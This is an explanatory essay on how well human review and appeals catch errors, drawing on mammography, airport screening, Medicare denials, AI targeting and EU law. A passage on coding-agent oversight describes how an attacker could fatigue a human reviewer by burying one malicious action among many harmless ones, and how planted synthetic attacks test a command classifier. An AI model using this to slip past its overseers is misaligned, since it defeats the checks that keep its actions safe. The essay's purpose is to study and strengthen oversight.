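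To see what a stricter criterion does, suppose a reviewer judges how suspicious each case looks and flags every case above some level. Suppose also that true cases score two standard deviations higher on average than clean ones.

| | Lenient criterion (0.7) | Strict criterion (1.5) |
|---|---|---|
| True cases missed | 10% | 31% |
| Clean cases wrongly flagged | 24% | 7% |

If 1% of 10,000 cases are true, the lenient criterion finds 21 more of them than the strict one but wrongly flags about 1,730 more clean cases, or 82 for each extra case found. If half the cases are true, it adds less than one false flag per extra case found. Reviewers who become stricter when targets are rare may therefore be right to do so. At 1% prevalence, even someone willing to accept 49 false flags to find one more cancer would prefer the strict criterion. The low-prevalence effect does harm when reviewers become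 stricter than the stakes justify, or when they stop looking too soon.

The hospital study may show both a change of criterion and a loss of discrimination. Its published error rates imply that discrimination fell from about 1.8 in the laboratory to 1.4 in the hospital. If a change of criterion alone had raised misses to 30%, false flags would have fallen to about 10%, but the observed rate was 20%. The estimate is rough because the study had only 50 clear mammograms, but it suggests that the radiologists were also less able to tell which mammograms were clear.

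Laboratory experiments probably exaggerate how much the criterion moves in most workplaces. Caruso and colleagues found a larger shift when people learned after every case whether they had been right, which few reviewers do. Larger studies also found smaller shifts, a sign of possible publication bias. Rarity can have the opposite effect when the category is vague. In some experiments without feedback, people who saw fewer clear examples of a category began to include milder ones. A fraud investigator who seldom sees real fraud might start to treat untidy paperwork as suspicious.

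### Approving by habit

The AI company Anthropic sells Claude Code, an agent that writes software and runs commands on the user's computer. In manual mode, it asks the user's permission before it acts. Users approve 97% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). A careful user would also approve 97% of requests if 97% were safe, so the figure alone doesn't prove carelessness. To learn whether users were checking, Anthropic needed to see how they responded to commands it knew were dangerous.

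Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research firm and gave them coding work in a test environment. They knew they were being evaluated but not what for. Partway through each session, one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command, which never ran. The testers refused it 143 times (13.6%). Anthropic's classifier, an AI system that checks commands, blocked the same commands 937 times (89%).

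The classifier blocked 800 commands that testers approved, and testers refused six that the classifier allowed. Asking a person about every command would therefore have added six catches to the classifier's 937. Testers caught about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. Some of that decline may reflect differences between testers, if those who reached 50 requests were the ones who hurried.

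Anthropic published these figures to explain why it was making the classifier the default in a product it sells. It gave no false-alarm rate, which matters because a classifier that blocked every command would also have caught all the dangerous ones. At one customer, Gusto, about 10% of sessions included a block, so the classifier doesn't stop work constantly, but this doesn't show how many blocks were correct. Real users may be more careful than the testers, who had no files of their own to protect. But even if users caught three times as many dangerous commands as the testers did, they would catch fewer than half as many as the classifier.

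Data from real use point the same way but are weaker. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged for review, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% with the classifier. An AI model graded the harm, and users had chosen which mode to work in. A quarter of interactive sessions start with permission requests switched off, so many users avoid the checks altogether.

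Users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval. This suggests that people read requests when they have a real decision to make. It doesn't measure safety checking, though, since users may reject a plan simply because they prefer another design.

Medication alerts again show why a high dismissal rate is hard to interpret. *Overrides of medication-related clinical decision support alerts in outpatients* (Nanji, Slight and colleagues, 2014) examined 157,483 prescription alerts from ordinary decision-support software, not AI. Doctors overrode just over half. The researchers reviewed a sample of the overrides and judged 53% appropriate, but the share was 92% for allergy alerts and only 12% for advice about patients' kidney function.

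Volume seems to make this worse. *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue in a clinical decision support system* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) found that clinicians became 30% less likely to accept a reminder with each additional one they received in a visit. They also accepted fewer when more of the reminders were repeats. A hospital that wants doctors to read the kidney warnings might therefore start by removing most of the allergy alerts.

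### Accepting the machine's answer

*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's output without adequate checking. It can affect reviewers who are neither tired nor bored, because the machine's answer settles doubts they would otherwise have investigated.

In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on the BI-RADS scale. Each image came with a suggested rating that the radiologists believed an AI system had produced. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust them. Of the other 40, 12 were wrong.

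| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
| Moderate | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 46% |

Some of these mistakes would not have changed a patient's care, because neighbouring ratings can lead to the same next step. The drop is still large, and experience only partly protected against it.

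Suppose a system is wrong in 1,000 of 10,000 cases. Reviewers who were right 80% of the time regardless of the system's output would correct 800 of those errors. At the rates in the right-hand column, reviewers would correct between 200 and 460. An organisation that measures its reviewers' accuracy without the system and assumes they will be as accurate with it will greatly overestimate how many errors they correct.

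Deference also varies with the setting. In the MASAI trial, radiologists recalled only a minority of the women with the AI's highest scores. People can be sceptical of a machine's frequent alarms and still trust it too much when it raises none.

### A model of a tiring reviewer

If attention runs down with use, sending more cases to a reviewer can reduce the number of dangerous ones caught. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, models this for coding agents. Software gives each proposed action a risk score and sends those above a threshold to a human. The chance that the human catches a dangerous action depends on n, the number of actions already reviewed, and on C, the number a person can review before tiring:

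reliability = 1 − 0.02 × (n − C) once n exceeds C, but never below 0.2

When C is 25, the reviewer is perfectly reliable for the first 25 actions. Reliability then falls by two percentage points with each further action until it reaches 20% at the 65th.

Suppose the software sends this reviewer 60 actions, 20 of them dangerous and spread evenly through the queue. Average reliability is 79%, so the reviewer catches about 16. If the software uses the lower threshold and sends 125 actions, 24 of them dangerous, average reliability falls to 48% and the reviewer catches about 12, which is four fewer even though the queue contains four more dangerous actions.

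Turan ran the model on 125 real examples of agent actions.

| Reviews before tiring | Best share of actions to send | Dangerous actions missed at that share | Dangerous actions missed if all are sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

The simulation involved no human reviewers. Turan chose the shape of the fatigue curve, and the finding that sending everything for review is worse follows largely from that choice, as Turan acknowledges. Turan also labelled the actions and counted 83 of the 125 as dangerous, so the exact percentages do not apply to work where dangerous actions are rare. The comparison with Anthropic's testers supports the direction of the curve but not its starting point of 100%, because those testers caught only about 17% of dangerous commands when fresh.

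The result also depends on the order of review. If the reviewer took the highest scores first, the extra cases would come last, so they couldn't tire the reviewer before the cases that mattered most. Each extra case would add at least a 20% chance of catching something, so sending more could never reduce the total caught. A fraud team can sort a day's flags this way, but someone who must approve an agent's commands one by one as they arrive cannot.

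An attacker could exploit the same weakness by hiding one malicious action among many harmless ones. In Turan's simulation, when the software sends 88% of routine actions to the reviewer, the attack succeeds 40% of the time after 50 harmless actions. When it sends only 26%, the reviewer does not tire until the attacker has submitted about 100 harmless actions.

### Planting cases with known answers

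The direct way to test reviewers is to slip cases with known answers into their normal work, as Evans and colleagues did with mammograms. They suggested that hospitals could do this routinely to audit their radiologists. Airports similarly use *threat image projection*, which adds stored X-ray images of weapons to the images of passengers' bags. The screener immediately learns from the system whether the weapon was a planted image.

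In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues examined about 1.2 million planted threat images shown to 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. The images appeared in 2.9% of bags. Screeners who caught more of them also did better in nearly 1,200 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint. The scores therefore give some indication of how well screeners detect real threats, even though screeners in an earlier study judged about a third of such images unrealistic.

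Scoring one person fairly takes many planted cases. Buser and colleagues found that about 100 per screener gave a reliability of 0.7, meaning that 70% of the variation in scores came from real differences between people and the rest from chance. They recommend at least 0.8, and ideally more than 0.9, before a score affects someone's job. By the standard formula they used, reaching 0.8 takes about 170 planted cases and 0.9 about 390. Planted cases that nearly everyone catches help little, because they hardly distinguish one screener from another.

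Screeners look at so many bags that they reach these numbers quickly, but a reviewer who handles 26 flags a day, 2% of them planted, would need about nine months to see 100 planted errors. An organisation with slower work can still measure its reviewers as a team. If they catch 80 of 100 planted errors, the 95% confidence interval for their true catch rate runs from about 71% to 87%. Reliably detecting a fall from 90% to 80% takes about 200 planted errors before the change and 200 after it.

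Careful placement can also show why review is failing:

| Suspected cause | How to test for it |
|---|---|
| Rare targets | Plant similar errors in a queue where errors are rare and in one where they are common |
| Habit | Plant errors at random points in a shift and compare early with late |
| Deference to the machine | Attach a wrong recommendation to some planted cases and no recommendation to others |

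Auditors should assign the cases at random, so that one group isn't harder than the other. They also need to plant clean cases, because a reviewer who rejects everything would catch every planted error. Airport systems that project only images of weapons record hits and misses but not false alarms. Evans and colleagues included 50 clear mammograms, so they could measure false alarms too.

Each test case also needs a right answer that is beyond dispute. Turan had an AI model label the same 125 actions from three points of view. It labeled 87 of them safe from the "pragmatic" point of view and 45 from the "cautious" one. If human reviewers differ as much, a test built on such cases would mostly measure their attitudes to risk. Biopsies establish whether a planted mammogram shows cancer, and a fraud team could use old cases that investigators have closed with good evidence.

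Finally, nobody should act on a planted case. Evans and colleagues gave theirs fictitious names and revealed that a case was a test only when a radiologist tried to file an abnormal report. In benefits work, the equivalent would be to block any letter or suspension for a planted case.

### Whether planting improves detection

Planted cases make targets seem more common, so they might reduce the low-prevalence effect as well as measure it. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026), 102 students looked for a letter T among Ls, with a T in 10% of displays. Adding 50 planted targets to 250 ordinary displays improved detection of the real ones, and false alarms stayed below 2.2%.

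Planting targets mainly helped people find real targets that resembled the planted ones. In another of their experiments, students looked for two different letters, one of which made up 80% of the planted targets. They found 79% of the real examples of that letter, up from 71% without planting. For the other letter, detection rose only from 67% to 70%, which could be chance. In a third experiment, eye tracking showed that students looked first at shapes similar to the planted target, which may explain the difference. If a bank planted only examples of stolen-card fraud, its staff might get better at spotting only that kind of fraud.

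Chen and Howe got less encouraging results when they compared two readers per image with a single reader who used the time saved to look at planted targets, which raised prevalence from 4% to 44%. In their more realistic experiment, which used blurred discs to represent tumours, planting targets increased both correct detections and false alarms. The single readers became more willing to report a tumour but not clearly better at telling tumours from harmless discs, and Chen and Howe advised against a clinical trial. Their study had only 14 first readers, so it could have missed a modest improvement.

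Both experiments used far more planted cases than the 1 to 4% that airports use. Becker and colleagues raised the share of displays with a target from 10% to 25%, and radiologists at a hospital that did the same would spend much of their time on fictitious patients. Becker and colleagues also cite research in which airports with threat image projection detected more threats than airports without it. This evidence from real work is encouraging, though the airports may have differed in other ways.

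Telling reviewers the result of each planted case seems to help. Becker and colleagues found that planting worked without feedback, but they recommend giving it because a reviewer who is never told about a missed target doesn't know it was there. This is consistent with the finding that feedback usually strengthens the low-prevalence effect, because ordinary feedback mostly confirms that there was nothing to find, while feedback on planted errors shows reviewers that there was something.

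Lying to reviewers about their results is a poor way to improve their accuracy. Kunar and colleagues falsely told some volunteers that they were missing about 40% of cancers while most people missed 20%. Those volunteers then missed fewer cancers but raised more false alarms, and they got no better at telling cases with cancer from cases without it. Stressing the medical importance of the task also reduced misses, without deception.

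### Raising prevalence by sorting

AI can make targets more common in the human queue by removing cases that are probably clean. In the 10,000-person example, if reviewers see only the system's 189 flags, the prevalence of targets in their queue is 48% instead of 1%.

The error rates from the hospital study give a rough idea of the possible gain. Radiologists who read all 10,000 cases and missed 30% of the 100 true ones would find 70. If they read only the 189 flagged cases and missed 12% of the 90 true ones among them, they would find 79, with about a fiftieth of the reading. But if the system's sensitivity were below about 80%, it would discard so many true cases that the radiologists would find fewer than by reading everything.

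This calculation is optimistic because it assumes that prevalence caused the whole difference between hospital and laboratory, and that the flagged cases are no harder than average. But the system's false flags are likely to be the disease-free cases that look most like disease, and reviewers might also defer to the flag. The meta-analysis supports the idea only indirectly, since it compared prevalence levels in experiments and did not test AI-sorted queues.

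Sorting also makes errors harder to catch among the cases the AI clears. Only 10 of the 9,811 unflagged people have the condition, a prevalence of 0.1%. At prevalences in that range, players of the airport game found barely a quarter of the banned items, and reviewers who know that the AI has cleared a case have another reason to hurry. In MASAI, one radiologist still read each low-scoring mammogram. An organisation that keeps such a safeguard should plant errors among the low-risk cases too, to learn whether reviewers still find them.

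### AI reviewers and their false alarms

AI reviewers do not get bored, and Anthropic's classifier caught dangerous commands far more often than people did. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, also tested the classifier by planting synthetic attacks in records of coding sessions. After Anthropic used some of these attacks to improve the classifier, its miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. On attacks Anthropic had never seen, the new version caught about half of those the old one had missed, but it also missed about 2% of those the old one had caught.

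An AI reviewer that catches errors can still overwhelm people with false alarms. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had five language models judge another assistant's restaurant recommendations against a customer's requirements. Half the recommendations were correct and half broke one requirement, and the models could always see the evidence of the violation. They caught at least 99% of the errors but also rejected 39% of the correct recommendations, and 60% when the answer included a detailed account of the assistant's checking. These rates come from versions of the task in which the customer reviews were not labelled with the restaurant they described.

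Labels helped a great deal. In about 60% of the false alarms in the unlabelled versions, the models complained that reviews were hard to match to restaurants, and labelling eliminated that complaint. With labels, Google's Gemma model wrongly rejected 5% of correct answers when no account of the checking came with them, but 30% when the account was most elaborate. The amount of detail had little effect on two Anthropic models. Alibaba's Qwen rejected up to 98% of correct answers in the unlabelled versions. It was also about as confident when it was wrong as when it was right, so an organisation could not filter out its mistakes by ignoring low-confidence rejections.

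The tasks were narrow, with 19 sets of restaurants and no hidden errors, so near-perfect detection may not carry over to harder work. False alarms matter more in practice than the experiment suggests, because half of its recommendations were wrong. If 1% of 10,000 pieces of work contained an error, a reviewer that caught 99% of the errors and rejected 39% of correct work would raise 99 true flags and about 3,860 false ones. Only 2.5% of its flags would be correct, so people checking them would again be looking for rare errors in a long queue. At Gemma's best false-alarm rate of 5%, there would be 495 false flags, and 17% of all flags would be correct.

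An organisation should measure an AI reviewer's false-alarm rate on a large sample of work known to be correct before letting the reviewer decide what people see.

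## Checking whether appeals and individual sign-off can carry the load

An error that a reviewer misses can still be found if the person affected appeals, or if the damage is serious enough to prompt an inquiry. Governments have long relied on these safeguards for serious, infrequent decisions such as search warrants. Critics of automated decision-making argue that the safeguards stop working once serious decisions become common.

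### Oversight built for rare decisions

Appeals and individual sign-off assume that an official has time to weigh each case, that the person affected can contest the decision, and that a wrong decision attracts enough notice for someone to ask how it happened. The argument is that at high volume, officials have less time, most people never appeal, and one mistake goes unnoticed among thousands. The safeguards would then still exist formally, but most errors would go uncorrected.

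Sign-off and appeals work in sequence, so weaknesses in them multiply:

uncorrected errors = wrong recommendations × (1 − share caught at sign-off) × (1 − share of the rest reversed on appeal)

If officials with plenty of time catch 80% of 1,000 wrong recommendations and appeals reverse half of the rest, 100 remain uncorrected. If hurried officials catch 20% and appeals reverse a tenth of the rest, 720 remain. Inquiries affect this calculation only in future years, by reducing the number of wrong recommendations.

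These figures are invented, and the arithmetic does not show that volume must have this effect. An organisation could hire more officials and make appeals easier. Each case needs its own check of whether the assumptions fail in practice and whether volume is the reason.

### Appeals against insurance denials

Medicare is the US public health insurance programme for older people and some disabled people. More than half of its members have chosen Medicare Advantage, in which private insurers provide the cover. These insurers require *prior authorization* for many treatments, meaning a doctor must get approval before treating the patient. A denial is a flag, and a false positive if Medicare's rules cover the treatment.

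The percentages below come from *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026), for which the health policy organisation KFF compiled the insurers' returns to the government.

| 2024 | Number | Share of the row above |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions | 52.8 million | – |
| Denied in full or in part | 4.1 million | 7.7% |
| Appealed to the insurer | about 470,000 | 11.5% |
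| Overturned in full or in part | about 380,000 | 80.7% |

Appeals therefore reversed about 9% of denials. The other 91% stood, nearly all of them because nobody appealed.

Volume does not seem to be the reason so few denials are appealed. Between 2019 and 2024, membership grew from 22 million to 33 million and requests grew with it, yet the share of denials appealed rose from 7.5% to 11.5%. If an appeal takes a reviewer an hour (an assumed figure), the 2024 appeals needed about 300 full-time reviewers, and appeals against all 4.1 million denials would have needed about 2,600. Hearing every case would therefore be expensive but manageable for insurers with 33 million members. The assumption that people can contest decisions fails here mainly because so few people appeal.

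The figures do not separate decisions that involved AI from the rest. Insurers do use AI, and KFF's *Examining the Potential Impact of Medicare’s New WISeR Model* (2026) notes that several large insurers have faced lawsuits and congressional investigations over algorithms that allegedly increased denials of care after a hospital stay.

That kind of care has the most detailed data. The inspector general of the US health department (HHS OIG) examined requests that 19 insurers handled in June 2024. Its report, *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials*, found that the insurers denied 12% of requests for admission to skilled nursing facilities, which give short-term nursing and therapy to people recovering from an illness or operation. Patients and their doctors appealed 18% of those denials, and the insurers overturned 95% of the denials appealed.

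One contractor, naviHealth, handled half of all requests. It denied 14% of them, compared with 11% for insurers that handled requests themselves. When patients appealed naviHealth's denials, the insurers overturned 97% of them. People already living in nursing homes were denied 40% of the time, compared with 11% for everyone else. The inspector general did not establish why, or what part software played.

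The companion report, HHS OIG's *The Three Largest Medicare Advantage Organizations Denied Requests for Long-Term Acute Care*, covers two costlier kinds of facility, where appeals succeeded much less often. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Deny Prior Authorization Requests for Post Acute Care* (2026) brings the results together. The last column is the product of the two before it.

| Type of care | Requests denied | Denials appealed | Appeals overturned | Share of all denials reversed |
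|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long-term care hospital | 65% | 36% | 36% | 13% |
| Inpatient rehabilitation | 54% | 31% | 43% | 13% |
| Skilled nursing facility | 12% | 18% | 95% | 17% |

Patients who win an appeal still wait longer for care. The initial denials delayed care by five to six days on average, and many of these patients pay for each extra day in hospital.

### Why the overturn rate describes only the appeals

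The 95% figure covers only nursing-facility denials that patients appealed, so it doesn't show that insurers were wrong about 95% of all the nursing-facility requests they refused. A letter from the Office of Rep. Suzan DelBene (2026), also signed by more than two dozen other members of Congress, mistakenly applies the figure to "denied prior authorization requests" for care after a hospital stay.

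Of every 1,000 nursing-facility denials, patients appealed 180 and insurers overturned 171. Nobody tested the other 820, so the appeals data are compatible with any error rate from 17% to 99%. The rate is 17% if all 820 were correct, in which case the insurers reversed every mistake, and 99% if all 820 were wrong.

Doctors are more likely to appeal when the patient clearly qualifies, which pushes the overturn rate above the error rate for all denials. The table fits this pattern, since the overturn rate is highest where the fewest people appealed. But selection can also lower the overturn rate, because some of the sickest patients have nobody to appeal for them, however strong their case. Kaiser patients appealed only 1.6% of denials, the lowest share of any large insurer, and Kaiser also had the lowest overturn rate, 51%.

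A reversal doesn't always mean that the first decision was wrong. The first request may have lacked a document that the appeal supplied. KFF says an insurer may also reverse a denial to keep the case from going to an outside reviewer, because losing there harms its quality rating.

Only a random sample of denials can settle the question. For HHS OIG's 2022 report *Some Medicare Advantage Organization Denials of Prior Authorization Requests Raise Concerns*, coding experts and doctors checked 250 denials that 15 large insurers issued in one week of June 2019. The patient qualified under Medicare's rules in 13% of them. For a simple random sample of that size, the 95% confidence interval would be about 9% to 18%.

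In the same year, patients appealed 7.5% of denials and insurers overturned more than 80% of those, or about 6% of all denials. If every overturned denial was wrong, appeals corrected about 6 of the 13 wrong denials in every 100, and the other 7 remained in place. About 8% of unappealed denials would then have been wrong, compared with more than 80% of appealed ones. This comparison is rough because the audit and the appeals data cover different insurers and periods.

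The estimate of wrong denials in 2024 varies by a factor of six depending on the rate used. Applying the overturn rate to all denials gives 3.3 million, while applying the audit's 13% gives about 530,000. The second figure is a better guide, although the audit is seven years old. The same issue arose in *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), a US Supreme Court case about disability benefits, where the parties cited reversal rates from 3.3% to 58.6%, depending on which decisions they counted.

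### WISeR

Traditional Medicare, which the government runs itself, has seldom required prior authorization. In January 2026, the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS) began a six-year pilot called WISeR in six states. Six technology companies use AI and other tools to review requests for about a dozen procedures, including steroid injections for back pain and skin substitutes for wounds. Most of this review is new, since doctors could previously perform the procedures without asking for approval. About 207,500 people in those states had one of the procedures in 2024, by KFF's count.

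CMS pays each company a share of the savings from requests that do not end in a paid claim. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group that opposes the programme's design, sued the agency and obtained records showing that two of the companies denied more than 20,000 requests in the first three months. In Texas, companies initially approved about 62% of requests, and the figure rose to 84% after physicians reviewed the others, according to Washington Post figures cited in the Medicare Policy Initiative's *CMS’s WISeR Model Faces Potential Repeal Following GAO Determination*.

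If physicians reviewed every request that failed the first check, they approved 58% of them, so at most 42% of the initial flags were correct. This is a poor result for the first check but a good one for sign-off, because doctors who accepted the software's output by habit would not have overruled it so often. The figures cover one company over a short period.

The clearest problem so far is delay. The companies are supposed to answer within three days, but CMS told the New Jersey contractor in February that 459 cases were waiting for a decision letter, some for 23 days. EFF found one request that had gone unanswered for 83 days. *New Medicare Scheme Uses AI and New Prior Authorization Requirement*, a report from the office of Senator Maria Cantwell, a critic of the pilot, says the University of Washington's hospitals waited 15 to 20 days on average. It also describes a 78-year-old man with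 severe back pain whose injection a contractor refused on March 4 and approved on March 30, after his doctor contested the refusal.

Delay also undermines the right to contest a decision, because patients cannot challenge a refusal they have not heard about. Hanson's *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings* reports that CMS wrote to Zyter, the Arizona contractor, that the company had sent no decision letters to doctors or patients. Zyter replied that the faults were technical and had not affected its clinical reviews. The Ohio contractor's software was unfinished a month before the launch, so the company told CMS it would approve every request until the software was ready.

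CMS defends the design in its *WISeR Model Frequently Asked Questions*. A clinician must review every denial, and doctors can resubmit a refused request as often as they like, at the company's expense. The agency audits decisions, cuts the pay of companies that score badly and can remove them. A company earns nothing from a denial that is reversed on appeal. The pilot also excludes emergencies and leaves coverage rules unchanged. As a precedent, CMS's notice in the Federal Register (2025) cites an earlier authorization scheme for routine ambulance trips, which did not increase emergency visits, hospital stays or deaths. That scheme saved about $650 million over four years, according to KFF.

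Some of these safeguards are weaker than they sound. EFF found that a low quality score reduces a company's pay by only 5 to 10%. Patients can appeal only a denied claim, so they must first have the procedure and risk having to pay for it. In 2022, appeals in traditional Medicare reversed only about 2% of authorization denials (6.4% were appealed, and 28.7% of those were overturned). If WISeR appeals had the same results, a company would keep its payment for about 98% of its denials. Resubmission is easier than an appeal and should reverse many more denials.

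Without published audits, nobody outside CMS can tell how many denials are wrong. In a June letter, DelBene asked for each state's appeal and overturn rates, which CMS had not released. Hanson notes that the agency's warning letters to four of the six companies do not show that patients lost care they needed. There is therefore early evidence of long delays, but very little evidence about accuracy.

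### Approving targets in Iran

Sign-off matters most in war, where the person harmed cannot appeal. American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first day of their campaign against Iran, on 28 February 2026. They used AI-assisted software to combine intelligence and help staff find and rank targets. The US military says people make the final decision on every strike.

The best-known claim about staffing predates the war. Emelia Probasco's *Building the Tech Coalition* (2024), a study for Georgetown University, reported that an American army corps using the Maven targeting system could match the output of a 2003 Iraq war targeting team with about 20 people instead of 2,000. The comparison is of output, not accuracy.

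If 20 people did approve 1,000 targets in a day, working around the clock, they would have had about 29 minutes of one person's time for each target. A staff of 2,000 would have had 48 person-hours for each. But no public evidence shows that so few people approved the Iranian targets, and planners may have studied many of them for months beforehand. The pace of the strikes isn't enough to tell how long anyone spent checking.

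One of the first day's strikes hit a girls' primary school in the southern city of Minab. Iranian authorities said it killed well over a hundred people, most of them children. According to press reports in March 2026, a preliminary American inquiry found that planners had relied on outdated data about the building, once part of a neighbouring naval base.

Nobody has shown publicly whether AI proposed the school as a target or moved it up the list, whether a person compared the record with a recent image, or whether a slower process would have caught the mistake. Planners made such errors before they had AI. In 1999 American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade after planners used out-of-date maps and databases.

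If the preliminary account is right, the officer signing off could have prevented the strike only by looking beyond the record. An officer who only rereads a stale entry will approve it, as happens with out-of-date stolen-car alerts. More time would help only if the officer used it to check independent evidence.

The assumption that serious mistakes prompt an inquiry held in Minab because the whole world could see what had happened. A missile that mistakenly destroys an empty warehouse may attract no attention, even if the error has the same cause. Similarly, a single refused nursing-home stay looks like an ordinary decision. The inspector general had to collect and compare records to discover that some insurers refused 23% of such requests and others 0.4%.

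### What EU law requires

European law requires human involvement in some automated decisions. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, restricts decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly serious effects. Where it allows them under a contract or with the person's consent, that person can give their own view, contest the result and ask for a human to intervene. In 2023 the EU's highest court extended the rule to a credit agency's scores when lenders rely heavily on them in deciding whom to refuse. A company therefore can't avoid the rule just by having an employee pass on the computer's answer.

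The EU's AI Act goes further for systems it classes as high-risk, which include many used in policing, public benefits, hiring and credit. Article 14 requires developers to build these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, stay alert to automation bias, disregard or reverse their output, and stop them. Article 26 requires organisations that use the systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. For systems that identify people from their faces or other biometric data, two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for police and border agencies. The Act does not cover military uses.

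These duties do not apply yet. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed the rules for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products covered by other EU safety laws.

The Act requires effective oversight, which takes more than a signature. But it sets no minimum time per case, maximum number of cases per person, or minimum share of errors that reviewers must catch. An agency could assign 400 files a day to a trained official with full authority and still argue that it had met the requirement. Whether regulators or courts will accept that argument is unknown.

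### Whether required oversight gives false assurance

Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) examined 41 such policies from around the world and argued that people are mostly unable to do what the policies ask, because they accept the software's mistakes and overrule its correct recommendations. It also argued that the policies make it easier to adopt unreliable software, since officials can answer any doubt about its accuracy by pointing to the person who signs off.

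The second defect is more serious. A weak safeguard is better than none if everything else stays the same, but an agency that counts on it may approve a system it would otherwise have rejected. Suppose a benefits agency will tolerate 100 wrongful suspensions a year and is offered software that would cause 400. It buys the software because it expects reviewers to catch 80% of the errors, leaving 80 wrongful suspensions. If reviewers catch only 20%, 320 remain. Without the promise of review, the agency would not have bought the software, and none of these suspensions would have happened.

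Required sign-off can also put the blame for a bad recommendation on the official who approved it, even though the developer chose the threshold and a manager set the pace of work. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash.

The evidence for Green's first point is strong where reviewers see a long run of harmless cases, as Anthropic's testers did when they approved most of the dangerous commands. It is weaker elsewhere. The Texas physicians overruled more than half of the refusals, and Utah's staff removed most of the voters whom a federal database had flagged. Both groups had a manageable number of doubtful cases and could consult evidence beyond the machine's answer. Required oversight can therefore work, but requiring it does not show that it does.

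Green proposes that an agency should have to show that its form of oversight works in practice before it uses an algorithm. The American Hospital Association (AHA) made a similar request when it asked CMS to record how long doctors spend on each denial that AI proposes and how many they overturn. Both numbers are easy to collect. Neither proves accuracy, since a doctor can be slow and wrong, but a median of 20 seconds and no reversals in 5,000 cases would be hard to defend.

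### Correcting causes across all cases

Legal scholars studied a version of this problem long before AI, in benefit programmes that decide millions of claims. Jerry Mashaw argued in *The Management Side of Due Process* (1974) that appeals cannot keep such programmes accurate, because few claimants appeal and a successful appeal usually corrects one file without changing the practice that led to the error. Mashaw proposed that agencies instead check samples of all their decisions, find out what caused the errors, and fix those causes everywhere.

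Suppose an insurer has denied 10,000 requests. Auditors check 400 of the denials at random and find 60 wrong, which implies about 1,500 wrong denials in total. In 45 of the 60, staff had applied a rule that should not exist, so that rule probably accounts for about 1,125 of the wrong denials. The insurer abolishes the rule and reopens every case in which staff used it. If one in five people wrongly denied would have appealed and won, appeals alone would have corrected only about 300 of the 1,500 errors.

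The audit of the 2019 denials found causes of this kind. Some insurers required steps that Medicare's rules do not, such as an X-ray before a more advanced scan. Others asked for more documents when the medical records already held enough. Some payments were wrongly refused because nobody had updated the insurer's software. The inspector general asked CMS for clearer guidance, and rules that applied from 2024 barred insurers from being more restrictive than traditional Medicare. A check of a few hundred files contributed to this change, which affected tens of millions of people. It is unclear how well the change worked. The share of requests denied rose from 6.4% in 2023 to 7.7% in 2024, but only another random audit could show whether fewer of the denials were wrong.

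AI should make this approach more productive, because software repeats the same mistake in every similar case, while clerks make different ones. An organisation can also rerun old cases after correcting the software. Finding the cause is difficult, because a machine-learning model may have no single rule to remove. Auditors can still look for what the wrong cases have in common, such as a type of patient or a source of data, and send all similar cases to a person until developers have retrained the model.

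Audits fail if managers use them to look good. *Due Process and Mass Adjudication* (Ames, Handan-Nader and colleagues, 2020) studied the board that hears American military veterans' benefits appeals. The board checked random samples of its draft decisions and reported high accuracy, but the checks did not noticeably reduce later appeals or reversals. Its reviewers counted only the most obvious errors, which kept the accuracy score high and left most problems uncorrected. The study involved human decisions, but an AI developer whose contract depends on an audit score would have the same incentive. An independent body should therefore choose the sample, define what counts as an error and publish the causes of the errors it finds.

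### The case for an individual hearing

A woman who loses her benefits because the system wrongly flagged her is owed an explanation and a chance to reply, even if the agency is right about 99.9% of other people. One reason is respect, since the state is using its power against her in particular. Another is that she may know things no database contains, such as that the wages on her record belong to someone with the same name. And an audit of 400 cases will probably miss an error that affects one person in 10,000.

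American courts have given this claim legal force but limited it. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the Supreme Court required a hearing before a state could end welfare payments, because people might otherwise have nothing to live on. Six years later, *Mathews v. Eldridge* allowed the government to stop disability payments first and hold the hearing afterwards. The court weighed the person's interest, the risk of error and how much another procedure would reduce it, and the burden on the government. The second factor can be measured, and a random audit is the best way to do so.

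The two approaches support each other. In the example with 1,500 wrong denials, abolishing the bad rule corrects 1,125 and leaves 375. If one in five of the remaining people appeal and win, another 75 get their treatment, for a total of 1,200. Successful appeals fall from 300 to 75, so hearing officers have more time for unusual cases. Appeals also help auditors, because when an official overturns a denial, the organisation can search for other cases with the same fault and correct them without waiting for complaints.

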